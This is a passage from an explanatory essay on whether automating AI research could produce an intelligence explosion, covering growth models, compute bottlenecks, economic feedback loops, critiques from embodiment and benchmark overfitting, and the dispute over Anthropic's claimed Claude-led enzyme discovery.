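The growth equation adds up research effort as if enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

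Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that are complements. *Capability* is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much AI gets done per unit of compute on the tasks within its reach. People do the rest. Even with unlimited compute, then, research can't exceed

human staff's own output ÷ (share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ (sigma) measures how easily one task can stand in for another. At the value he uses, 0.61, unlimited AI help multiplies a research staff's output by about 6 if AI can do half the tasks, and by about 370 if it can do nine-tenths of them.

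Self-sustaining acceleration needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, because neither can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, more copies can run, but they are held up by the tasks that only people can do. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of tasks, but the same compute is spread across them, so AI does no more work in total. Each has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. They do in 49 per cent of his simulations, and the r for efficiency is usually the lower of the two.

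Tadepalli's model doesn't require the full automation that many other models start from. AI never takes over every task, but the share left to people can shrink fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it doesn't show whether a shortage of compute for either would stop AI from improving itself.

### When experiments run short

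Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks the best objection to an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware is a shortage of compute for experiments. Researchers have to test ideas to learn which ones work, so past some point extra AI copies would just be waiting for chips. He sets out the objection and his replies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025).

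The formal version uses a formula that economists apply to labour and machinery. Let L be research labour and K experimental compute, and set both to 1 for today:

pace of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements. In that case, if L grows without limit while K stays at 1, L^ρ approaches zero and the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2, this limit is 32 times today's pace, no matter how many copies there are or how clever they are.

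| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum pace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 32 times | no limit |

Even the maximum wouldn't last, because ideas keep getting harder to find as the copies approach it, and progress eventually slows. Epoch researchers used a manufacturing estimate of −0.4 to argue that an explosion would soon end.

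Davidson thinks ρ is closer to zero in AI research, for several reasons. Economists measured ρ in industries where the ratio of labour to capital varied perhaps twofold, while an explosion would change that ratio by many factors of ten. Their estimates also concern the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would go if every colleague were as good as the company's best, and their median answer was six times.

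Estimates over longer periods also tend to give a higher ρ, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast copies might reorganise AI research in days or weeks. They could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or turn to improvements that need little compute. The objection succeeds only if a shortage of compute would block every route to better AI. Davidson also doubts the lowest maximum speeds in the table. He finds a limit below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, though he admits that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

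The most important reply, I would say, is the one that changes what K stands for.

Researchers need compute to run experiments, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on a model of given ability. K and L in the formula then both grow in proportion to A, so research effort does too. The maximum disappears for any value of ρ, and the condition on r applies again.

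A sceptic can answer that only large experiments show what will work in the largest models. If each one takes 1 per cent of a company's compute, the company can run at most a hundred at a time, and better algorithms don't change that. Davidson replies that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer such experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence that researchers can learn from smaller experiments, but weaker evidence about a company whose compute has stopped growing, because researchers had more compute almost every year of that decade.

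Davidson's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a shortage of compute matters little at first but could well stop the explosion after efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

### How big and how quick

Forethought's simulation estimates how large and fast an explosion would be. It uses the growth equation, holds experimental compute fixed, and assumes that software eventually reaches a limit to how good it can get. The simulation starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. It sets ρ = 0, which means that compute slows research but doesn't cap it.

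In this model, extra speed accelerates research more than a proportional increase in copies. If λ is 0.6 and labour accounts for half of progress, 30 times as many copies multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Thinking 30 times faster multiplies it by 30^0.5, or about 5.5, because there is no parallelization penalty. Together they make research about 15 times faster. By the same formula, 900 times as many copies at human speed would make it only about 8 times faster, though they would do just as many hours of thinking.

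Other methods, including surveys of AI researchers, gave initial speed-ups of 5 to 28 times for roughly this level of AI. Forethought chose a cautious median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements. It adjusted historical estimates to get a median of 1.2 for r. It guessed that efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limit. The first 2 to 6 would make AI training as efficient as a person's lifetime learning, and the rest would come from better data and better ways of learning than the brain's.

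In the simulations, there is about a 60 per cent chance that software alone produces at least three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it produces at least ten. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to compute and half to software, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement.

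Much of the 60 per cent comes from the initial jump, as the median values show. Efficiency first doubles in about 11 days, compared with three months before automation, but each later doubling is only about 3 per cent quicker than the last. Forethought assumes that r falls steadily to zero at the limit, so r drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, and progress then slows. An eightfold speed-up that stayed constant for a year would deliver eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress. Fitting ten years of progress into one depends much more on the feedback loop, because r has to stay favourable for a long time and the limit has to be far away.

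### The time each round takes

The growth equation assumes that each improvement enlarges the research workforce immediately. In practice there is a delay, because somebody has to test the improvement, build it into a new system and often train a new model. Ord calls the time one cycle of improvement takes the *generation time*, and shows that it changes what growth r > 1 can produce.

His example is a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. As in the earlier invented example, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. But if each round of improvement takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

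Growth could still be extremely fast. If each round brings a larger proportional gain than the last, progress eventually overtakes any exponential, even if every round takes a month. A mathematical singularity requires rounds whose length shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Rounds of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on meet this condition, but rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink too slowly. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds can keep getting shorter indefinitely.

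He doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity, so his argument does not refute the many-copies scenario, but it does make the dates from the continuous equation unreliable. In the example with r at 1.5, the equation reaches infinity after 7.7 years because the last doublings take almost no time. Forethought tested a variant in which each new generation of AI has to be trained from scratch and found much the same overall picture, but over a range of speeds far short of infinity.

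Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay in from the start. His *reproduction number*, much like Yudkowsky's *k*, measures whether a small improvement leads to a larger or smaller one in the next round:

reproduction number = gain in research productivity × share that survives development ÷ rate at which research gets harder

In an invented example, the gain is 0.5, 60 per cent of it survives, and the hardening rate is 0.25. The number is then 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.25 = 1.2, and improvements build on one another. If slow testing and review let only 40 per cent of the gain through, the number falls to 0.8 and the effects of each improvement die away.

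Extra staff or compute can speed up research in this model without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress doesn't prove that AI is driving its own improvement. Extra staff or compute also can't speed up the feedback without limit. For example, with a reproduction number of 1.5 and a development cycle of six months, the effect of a small improvement takes at least ten months to double.

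Burtsev also finds that several laboratories can cross the threshold together when none would cross it alone. An improvement at one may help a second, whose better tools then help a third. Monitoring only one company's research loop could therefore miss a self-amplifying process that runs across the industry.

### Adding the economic loop

The discussion so far has held compute fixed. The economic loop lets it grow, which eases some of the shortages above. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research in several sectors of the economy, where progress in one helps the others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome diminishing returns. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent elsewhere leads to a singularity within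 six years. Bottlenecks don't change that result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a condition that researchers could check against data. It represents AI progress as a network of arrows, each labelled with an elasticity. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. If a one per cent rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and a one per cent rise in capability speeds up research by 0.7 per cent, that loop has a strength of 0.35.

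With compute fixed, the growth equation has two feedback loops. In the first, which has strength 1 − β, past progress affects how easy the next improvement is to find. In the second, called the *core feedback loop*, higher efficiency raises capability, which speeds up research. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the two strengths add up to more than 1. In the simple case where copies do all the research, the core loop has strength λ, so the condition is 1 − β + λ > 1, which is equivalent to r > 1.

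The elasticities can change as AI improves. Suppose two parts of training use the same amount of compute and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that part's compute by a factor of 100 cuts the total by slightly less than half, and improving it further saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI is improving the parts it is good at, then stalls when the other parts use most of the compute. Shortages of people, data or any of the three kinds of compute can weaken the loop similarly.

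Once income can buy compute and data, the condition becomes:

core loop + loops through training compute and data + loops through experimental and inference compute > 1

Here the core loop is divided by β, so it already includes the growing difficulty of ideas. The table calculates the sum using invented elasticities. In both columns, β is 0.5 and the core loop is the one above. A one per cent rise in training compute raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and the same rise in data raises it by 0.3 per cent. A one per cent rise in both experimental and inference compute speeds up research by 0.6 per cent. The columns differ only in how much income rises when capability rises by one per cent.

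| Loop | Income rises 0.2% | Income rises 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Core loop | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Through training compute and data | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Through experimental and inference compute | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Total | 0.98 | 1.12 |

In both columns the core loop is too weak to sustain acceleration alone, but with the stronger response of income the total still exceeds 1. So an r below 1 would rule out an explosion on fixed hardware, but not the many-copies scenario as a whole. In Cunningham and colleagues' own rough calibration, which leaves out the economic loops, today's feedback is below the threshold but getting stronger.

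"Income" in this model can mean a country's output or a single company's revenue. A company that is small compared with the chip market can buy more chips without raising their price much, so its loop may strengthen well before AI visibly affects the wider economy. The assumption that compute grows in step with income is harder to meet for the whole industry, because chip factories and power stations have to be built first. According to the paper, the larger economic loops will probably be slower, and a total above 1 does not indicate how many years each cycle takes.

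## Arguments that thinking without a body is not enough

A growth model can include a shortage of experiments, data or factory workers, but an economist still has to judge how severe the shortage would be. Two of the five premises depend on that judgement. Premise 4 is that experiments, data and physical inputs do not hold progress back, and premise 5 is that skill at AI research carries over to the wider economy.

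Critics of these premises start from the fact that AI copies would supply only *disembodied cognition*, which is thinking done by software that can interact with the physical world only through instruments, robots or people. Their arguments differ from there, and one that seriously weakens the case for the economic loop may barely affect the case for the research loop.

### Knowledge that only experiments can supply

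In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. His main counterexamples come from medicine. He argues that nobody could work out how human cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain the answer. Somebody has to run experiments, many of the results will conflict, and resolving those conflicts takes more experiments.

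Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, makes a similar point about AI itself. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, he says that a system can't keep improving itself unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. He adds that programs that refine themselves in response to feedback have existed for decades. The article describes a recent example, A-Evolve-Training, which tested training techniques on a language model with 30 billion weights over four rounds, using the results of each round to plan the next. The model's test scores rose a little.

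That experiment took place entirely on computers, as much AI research does. Researchers test a new training method by training a model with it, and an AI copy can start the run, read the results and plan another run without any physical action. The research loop may still run short of compute for experiments, but it doesn't need a physical laboratory. It doesn't strictly need better hardware either, since better algorithms let the same chips run more copies. Bentley's demand for hardware applies mainly to the economic loop, which can't grow much without new chip factories.

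When experiments are slow, a project's length depends heavily on how many of them a clever researcher needs. Suppose a drug project takes ten rounds, each with a month of planning and three months in the laboratory, for a total of 40 months. If planning took no time, the project would still last 30 months. But if better planning also cut the number of rounds from ten to four, it would last 12 months, with the same cells and technicians. Kelly is surely right that the number of rounds can't fall to zero. How far it can fall depends on what scientists have overlooked in the data they already have and on how badly they choose experiments now.

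AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, gives some support to each side. A biologist can get a predicted shape from it without months of laboratory work. But its strength comes from specialised data that scientists had collected over decades, as Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* points out.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a test in which two of the company's models designed proteins for 15 targets, with little human involvement after the first prompt, and a laboratory checked the designs. More than 20 per cent of the designs worked, so each success took up to five laboratory tests on average. The success rate ranged from zero for the hardest target to 90 per cent for the easiest. Most were standard targets that scientists had already studied extensively, which probably helped.

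Amodei accepts a good part of Kelly's argument. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals, machines and people all take time to respond, and experiments often have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and a cleverer physicist might not do much better.
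- Some systems are chaotic, so small errors in measurement soon ruin anybody's predictions.
- People set limits through laws, customs and reluctance to change.
- The laws of physics rule some things out altogether.

He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing faster laboratory tests to replace slow animal tests. He imagines AI doing a biologist's whole job by controlling laboratory robots or telling people which experiments to run, as a professor directs graduate students.

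Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about ten times. This is small compared with the millions of copies he describes, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, because he expects the physical world to slow them down. He and Kelly therefore agree that there would be a delay but disagree about its size.

### Surroundings and culture

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence is skill at the problems presented by a particular body and surroundings, rather than a quantity inside a brain. A human brain in the body of an octopus would probably do badly, and a child who grows up without human company never acquires most human abilities. People can do so much because earlier generations left them language, tools, books and institutions. On this view, a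 single mind, human or artificial, could not design a much better one alone. Only a civilisation could, and civilisation has been improving itself for a long time without an intelligence explosion.

However, language models learn from the writing of that same civilisation, so every copy starts with a large share of its culture. Many copies could also build their own surroundings of shared code, experiment logs and notes. And even if all minds need culture, some can use it better than others. For example, a chimpanzee raised in a human household full of books doesn't learn to read them.

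Chollet's argument is more convincing as a warning about what the copies would lack. They learn from what people have written down, which leaves out much of what a nurse or a site foreman knows. They are also very similar to one another. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects that today's groups of agents are many sessions that share the same training, while an improvement loop needs varied inputs. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound turns to noise.

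His evidence is a study in which researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the work. The agents handled the engineering, but they kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed and made poor use of feedback. This was an early test on two papers, and it doesn't show that sameness was the cause, because a single agent with poor judgement would behave the same way. Still, if every copy shares that fault, adding copies won't produce one that recognises when to start again.

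### What a datacentre can check

Salvaggio attributes many recent gains in coding and mathematics to *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the model's answers. A program can run code or compare two numbers, but it can't easily check whether a merger was wise.

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) uses this to argue against premise 5. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed predicts that an AI improving itself inside an isolated datacentre would look more and more superintelligent on tests, but much of what it gained would not work outside.

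He first argues that models become good at what developers let them practise, and that there is little sign of a general ability that spreads to everything else. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI developers, says that each environment takes one engineer a week to build and is meant to fix one observed failure. If skills transferred widely, developers would have less reason to buy so many. All six models that Epoch AI tested on its own staff's work failed, which is consistent with his argument.

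Most jobs also lack the data an AI would need to practise them. Programmers have left behind enormous amounts of code, but for most other jobs the internet contains descriptions, commentary and advice rather than the work itself. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example won't remove the need for examples of the work. Reed guesses that without the internet, producing the data to train coding models would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he says most occupations are in that position now.

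The copies could try to simulate the missing practice. Simulation works well when somebody knows the rules, as in chess. Without the rules, the copies can't tell whether success in the simulation means success outside it. Software is one of the easiest kinds of work to check, yet Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software.

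He also makes an argument, which he traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek, that some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody can look up how buyers will respond to a new product at an untried price, because the buyers haven't decided yet. If that is right, even a perfect simulator would lack some of the inputs it needs.

An AI that learned quickly on the job would not need most of this preparation. Reed replies that researchers in a datacentre couldn't tell which learning method was best without testing it on a wide range of real problems. This is the weakest part of his case, because a developer can keep some games, programming languages and scientific data sets out of training and measure how quickly a system learns them. Those tests would miss some important skills, but people's ability to learn developed long before aircraft or companies existed, and it turned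 out to work for both.

The other reply is that the copies wouldn't be confined to the datacentre, because in the economic loop they work for customers. A million copies put in as many hours in five minutes as a person does in a 40-year career. The developer would still have to get permission to use the customers' records, find out how each job turned out and retrain the model. Some results would also arrive slowly. If a copy recommends a site for a factory, it may be years before anyone knows whether the advice was good. A commenter on Reed's essay suggested that firms would start with industries where deployment is easy, and that more general ability would grow from there.

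Reed would accept much of this. He thinks superintelligence is possible but will require a long, expensive process of putting AI to work and collecting the results. He expects companies that own good records of real work to gain bargaining power. AI developers might take over whole lines of business, or build factories and pay the workers to wear cameras. He mainly disputes the idea that a research loop could produce broad superintelligence in private and surprise everybody. An economic loop could supply the data he thinks is missing, but only as fast as the jobs that generate it get done.

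### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues give a formal version of the same worry. They split AI capability into a *narrow* part, which helps to improve algorithms, and a *broad* part, which raises economic output. Only the narrow part feeds back into research. Algorithmic efficiency can therefore accelerate even if broad capability hardly changes, as long as

self-feedback + narrow capability loop > 1

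Self-feedback is the loop of strength 1 − β in the growth equation. For broad capability to accelerate as well, a third term has to go into the sum:

self-feedback + narrow capability loop + change in pass-through > 1

*Pass-through* is the percentage gain in broad capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by one per cent. The third term is the percentage change in pass-through for the same rise in efficiency. If pass-through stays constant, the term is zero and both kinds of capability accelerate together. If better algorithms help less and less with ordinary jobs, the term is negative.

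In an invented example, self-feedback is 0.5 and the narrow loop is 0.7, which add up to 1.2, so efficiency accelerates. Each one per cent rise in efficiency also reduces pass-through by 0.3 per cent, which lowers the sum for broad capability to 0.9, so its growth slows. By the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold, the company's researchers see it growing about four times as fast as at the start, while customers see broad capability growing at half its initial rate.

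The two parts overlap in practice. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to cover much of programming and mathematics as well as AI research, because a program can check the answers in all three. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and they can imagine breakthroughs in computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields.

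They also describe how narrow progress could turn into broad progress. An AI optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover a method for learning from very few examples and updating its own weights while it works. AI might also learn to design practice environments, which would replace the engineer's week of work in Mechanize's example.

Existing data don't yet show how pass-through behaves. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the response of capability to efficiency is roughly constant, because scores on Epoch AI's general capability index have risen by a steady amount each time training compute has been multiplied by a given factor. But that index combines benchmark scores, and if Reed is right, a narrow acceleration would look broad on benchmarks. A better test would track how much paid work of many kinds each new model can finish to an employer's satisfaction.

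### When thinking is free and the rest is not

Even if the copies became excellent at every kind of mental work, most products would still need materials and physical work. Suppose a chair costs $100 to make, of which $50 pays for design, planning and administration and $50 for timber and carpentry. If mental work becomes free and the other costs stay the same, the chair costs $50, and a budget of $1 million buys 20,000 chairs instead of 10,000. Further improvements in thinking cannot raise that number while timber and carpentry still cost $50 per chair.

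The limit of two assumes that the other half of the cost is unchanged. If free design work leads to chairs that need half as much timber and carpentry, a chair costs $25 and the same budget buys four times as many as before. Economists use σ to measure how easily one input can replace another, and Tadepalli applies it to research tasks. When σ is zero, every chair needs a fixed amount of each input. The table shows how many times as much a budget buys when mental work is free and physical inputs keep their price.

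| Mental share of the original cost | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times |

A single buyer can spend the savings on more carpentry, but a whole economy can do so only if it gains more carpenters. When σ is zero and half of all workers have mental jobs, output doubles only if all of those workers retrain for physical jobs. If none do, the economy produces no more chairs than before, and the savings on design go to carpenters as higher wages.

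Models of this type are called *weak-link* models because the hardest step to improve sets the limit. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones apply the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). As machines make some tasks cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and growth comes to depend on tasks that are essential but hard to improve. This has already happened with farming, which once occupied most workers. Food is now such a small part of spending in rich countries that doubling farm productivity again would add little to total output.

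The same paper also shows how growth can continue. In one version of the model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If they are plentiful enough to do those tasks well, output per worker eventually grows at a rate of

fraction of remaining tasks automated each year ÷ (1 − σ)

With σ at 0.5, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of about 2 per cent, close to the recent rate in rich countries. Automating 10 per cent each year gives growth of about 20 per cent. A weak link therefore limits growth only while it stays weak. How long physical work remains a weak link depends largely on robots.

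Shulman answers that people could do physical work under AI direction until there were enough robots. A worker with a phone or headset could show an AI the job and follow its instructions step by step, so people without training could do skilled work. Meanwhile, companies would convert factories to build robots, much as carmakers switched to military production in the Second World War. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year. At about 1.5 tonnes each, they weigh as much as 1.35 billion robots of 100 kilograms. Weight is a crude guide, though, since a robot needs large numbers of precise motors and sensors that car factories don't make. Shulman also assumes that software is the main limitation of today's robots.

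Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D* (2025) that research explains only a modest part of past economic growth, and that automating work across the economy matters more. Because a researcher's job involves much more than abstract reasoning, they expect that AI able to do all of it could also do most other jobs. They therefore expect AI to spread through ordinary work before it takes over research completely. They agree with the critics about the research loop, but they expect the economic loop to produce very fast growth.

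Institutions are harder to speed up than factories. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), distinguish inventing AI methods from adopting them, which is slower and moves at the pace of people and organisations. Electric motors took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners had to rebuild the factories around them and reorganise the work.

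New firms made up mostly of AI copies could avoid some of that delay, since they would have no old habits to change, but they would still need customers, permits and land. Local opposition can also block the data centres that the loop itself needs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

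### The enzyme dispute

*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, September 2026) bears on several of these arguments. It claims that Anthropic's model Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company had formed a biology group that spring and built its own laboratory.

The scientists gave Claude five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked it to find interesting new ones. About 950 agents then searched databases of gene sequences for 21 hours. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that the agents gathered more than 200,000 possible examples, picked out about 3,500 systems and examined about 20 closely. One agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have a row of repeated DNA segments beside a reverse transcriptase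 gene. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic claimed that Claude was the first to recognise that the repeats and a second protein, of unknown function, were parts of one system.

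If all 950 agents ran throughout, they worked a combined 19,950 hours, about ten years of full-time work for one person. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need weeks or months for the same analysis. The agents may therefore have used far more total effort than a person would, but they finished within a day. An owner with enough compute may accept this inefficiency for work that can be split up this well.

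The search also shows how much thinking can extract from old experiments. The databases held DNA that people had collected from oceans, soil and other habitats. A 2022 experiment had recorded the RNA in bacteria infected by one of the viruses, and Anthropic's team found that the repeats produced many small RNA molecules, which the original researchers hadn't been looking for. Kelly underrates this kind of discovery. But the next step needed a laboratory, where human scientists put the repeats into *E. coli* and saw small RNA molecules again. They have not yet shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses the RNA, or what the system does for the virus.

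Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that all of Anthropic's experiments are done by hand, though Amodei didn't rule out letting Claude operate the equipment one day. Scripps News quotes Gustavo Sudre of King's College London as saying that most of the work is getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London said that laboratory robots are not close to handling the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

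Then Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery wasn't new. In *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times, he said he and his colleagues had studied these enzymes for four years and used Claude for about three of those years. They had shared unpublished findings with it, including drafts of his dissertation and a paper. They had also noticed the repeats in the same 2022 data more than a year earlier. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said many people in the field knew about these systems.

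Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. In an email to CNN, which Scripps News quotes, Mestre said he couldn't show that the company had taken his work. He thought it more likely that human direction and existing knowledge had played a larger part in the search than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists and other experts.

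The dispute over who noticed the repeats first is poor evidence that finding them required a body, because Mestre's group also relied heavily on computer analysis of data that others had collected. The dispute is more relevant to Chollet's argument, because experts chose a promising family of enzymes, supplied the examples and judged the result. Anthropic hasn't published the exact prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the discovery depended on the experts' choices.

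The aftermath casts some doubt on the idea that deployment will supply the data AI companies lack. If Claude had learned from Mestre's drafts, it would have done so in the way Reed describes, where a model learns unpublished things from customers' unfinished work. Anthropic says this didn't happen. Mestre is moving his projects to other companies' models anyway, and Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate before giving these tools their unpublished results.

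## Estimates from the history of research

In the growth models, AI progress speeds itself up if *r*, the returns to research, is above 1 and a shortage of compute for experiments doesn't prevent this. Researchers have tried to estimate *r* and the effect of such a shortage from past data. If growth has been steady, *r* is the number of times a technology has doubled divided by the number of times the research effort behind it has doubled, but neither count is easy to measure.

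### Harder ideas and high returns

Economists usually start from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Chad Jones and colleagues. It compares progress in fields from farming to computer chips with the number of researchers behind it, and finds that each researcher now adds much less than in the past. To keep doubling the density of chips on schedule, for example, the industry needs more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study as evidence that steady progress in ordinary industries takes ever more research.

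Premise 3 allows for that, because it requires only that added effort outrun the growing difficulty, as it did in chips. Density doubled about every two years, or some 20 times in four decades, while research effort doubled just over four times, which makes r about 5. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites separate estimates of about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for graphics chips since 2006, but notes that both may be somewhat high. This did not lead to runaway progress in chips because better chips, unlike better AI software, did not supply the industry with more researchers.

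### Returns to research on software

For software, Forethought relies largely on work by Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with the number of researchers in each field. The last row of the table is Forethought's own, rougher calculation. The median family of algorithms improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year.

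| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles with true-or-false variables | 3.5 |
| Algorithms of all kinds | about 4 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to modern AI, and its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. The researcher counts are crude because they treat a newcomer and a leading scientist alike. The image recognition figure also measures the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of copies depends on the compute needed to run one.

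Forethought then adjusts for what the data leave out. Improvements made after the main training run could raise r by up to a factor of two, and so could entirely new abilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss. That gives a best guess of 1 to 4. But the computers in all these fields kept getting faster, so researchers could find the easy ideas at each new scale. On fixed hardware they would have only one scale, so Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2. Both adjustments are judgement calls, and either is large enough to move r across the threshold.

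Software could still improve very quickly for a year if r is slightly below 1. For example, if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but software improves about 30-fold in under a year.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have since estimated their own model. According to the blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. As with chips, this could be true whether r is above or below 1.

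### How fast software has improved

Estimates of r for language models depend heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI collects the published estimates of this growth rate. Their central values range from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year, and their error ranges together span 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

One way to make such an estimate is to choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it, and measure how quickly the training compute they needed fell. Usually only a handful of models qualify, so the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would rise 244 million-fold in a year.

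The other way is to fit a statistical model that relates compute, ability and time. Ho's own paper used this method and estimated a 3-fold gain a year, but it assumed that every company had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, pointed out that this is false and that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower. All the estimates also miss much of what companies do after the main training run, because companies rarely publish how much compute that work takes.

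Ho's best guess is a 10-fold gain a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. The table shows what different rates would imply for r.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if research effort doubles each year | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 50-fold | 5.6 | 3.6 |

Ho writes that replacing the older 3-fold estimate with a 10-fold one should make r several times larger. In the table, r only about doubles, but that would still put it well above 1.

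### Gains that appear only at large scale

A 10-fold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models' designs are not that different.

Better data probably explains part of it. Companies now filter their training text, pay for specialist examples and train small models on the output of large ones. DistilBERT, an early small model trained this way, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's ability for 3 per cent of its training compute. But somebody had to train the larger model first, so gains like this show how little compute others need to catch up rather than how quickly the leader advances.

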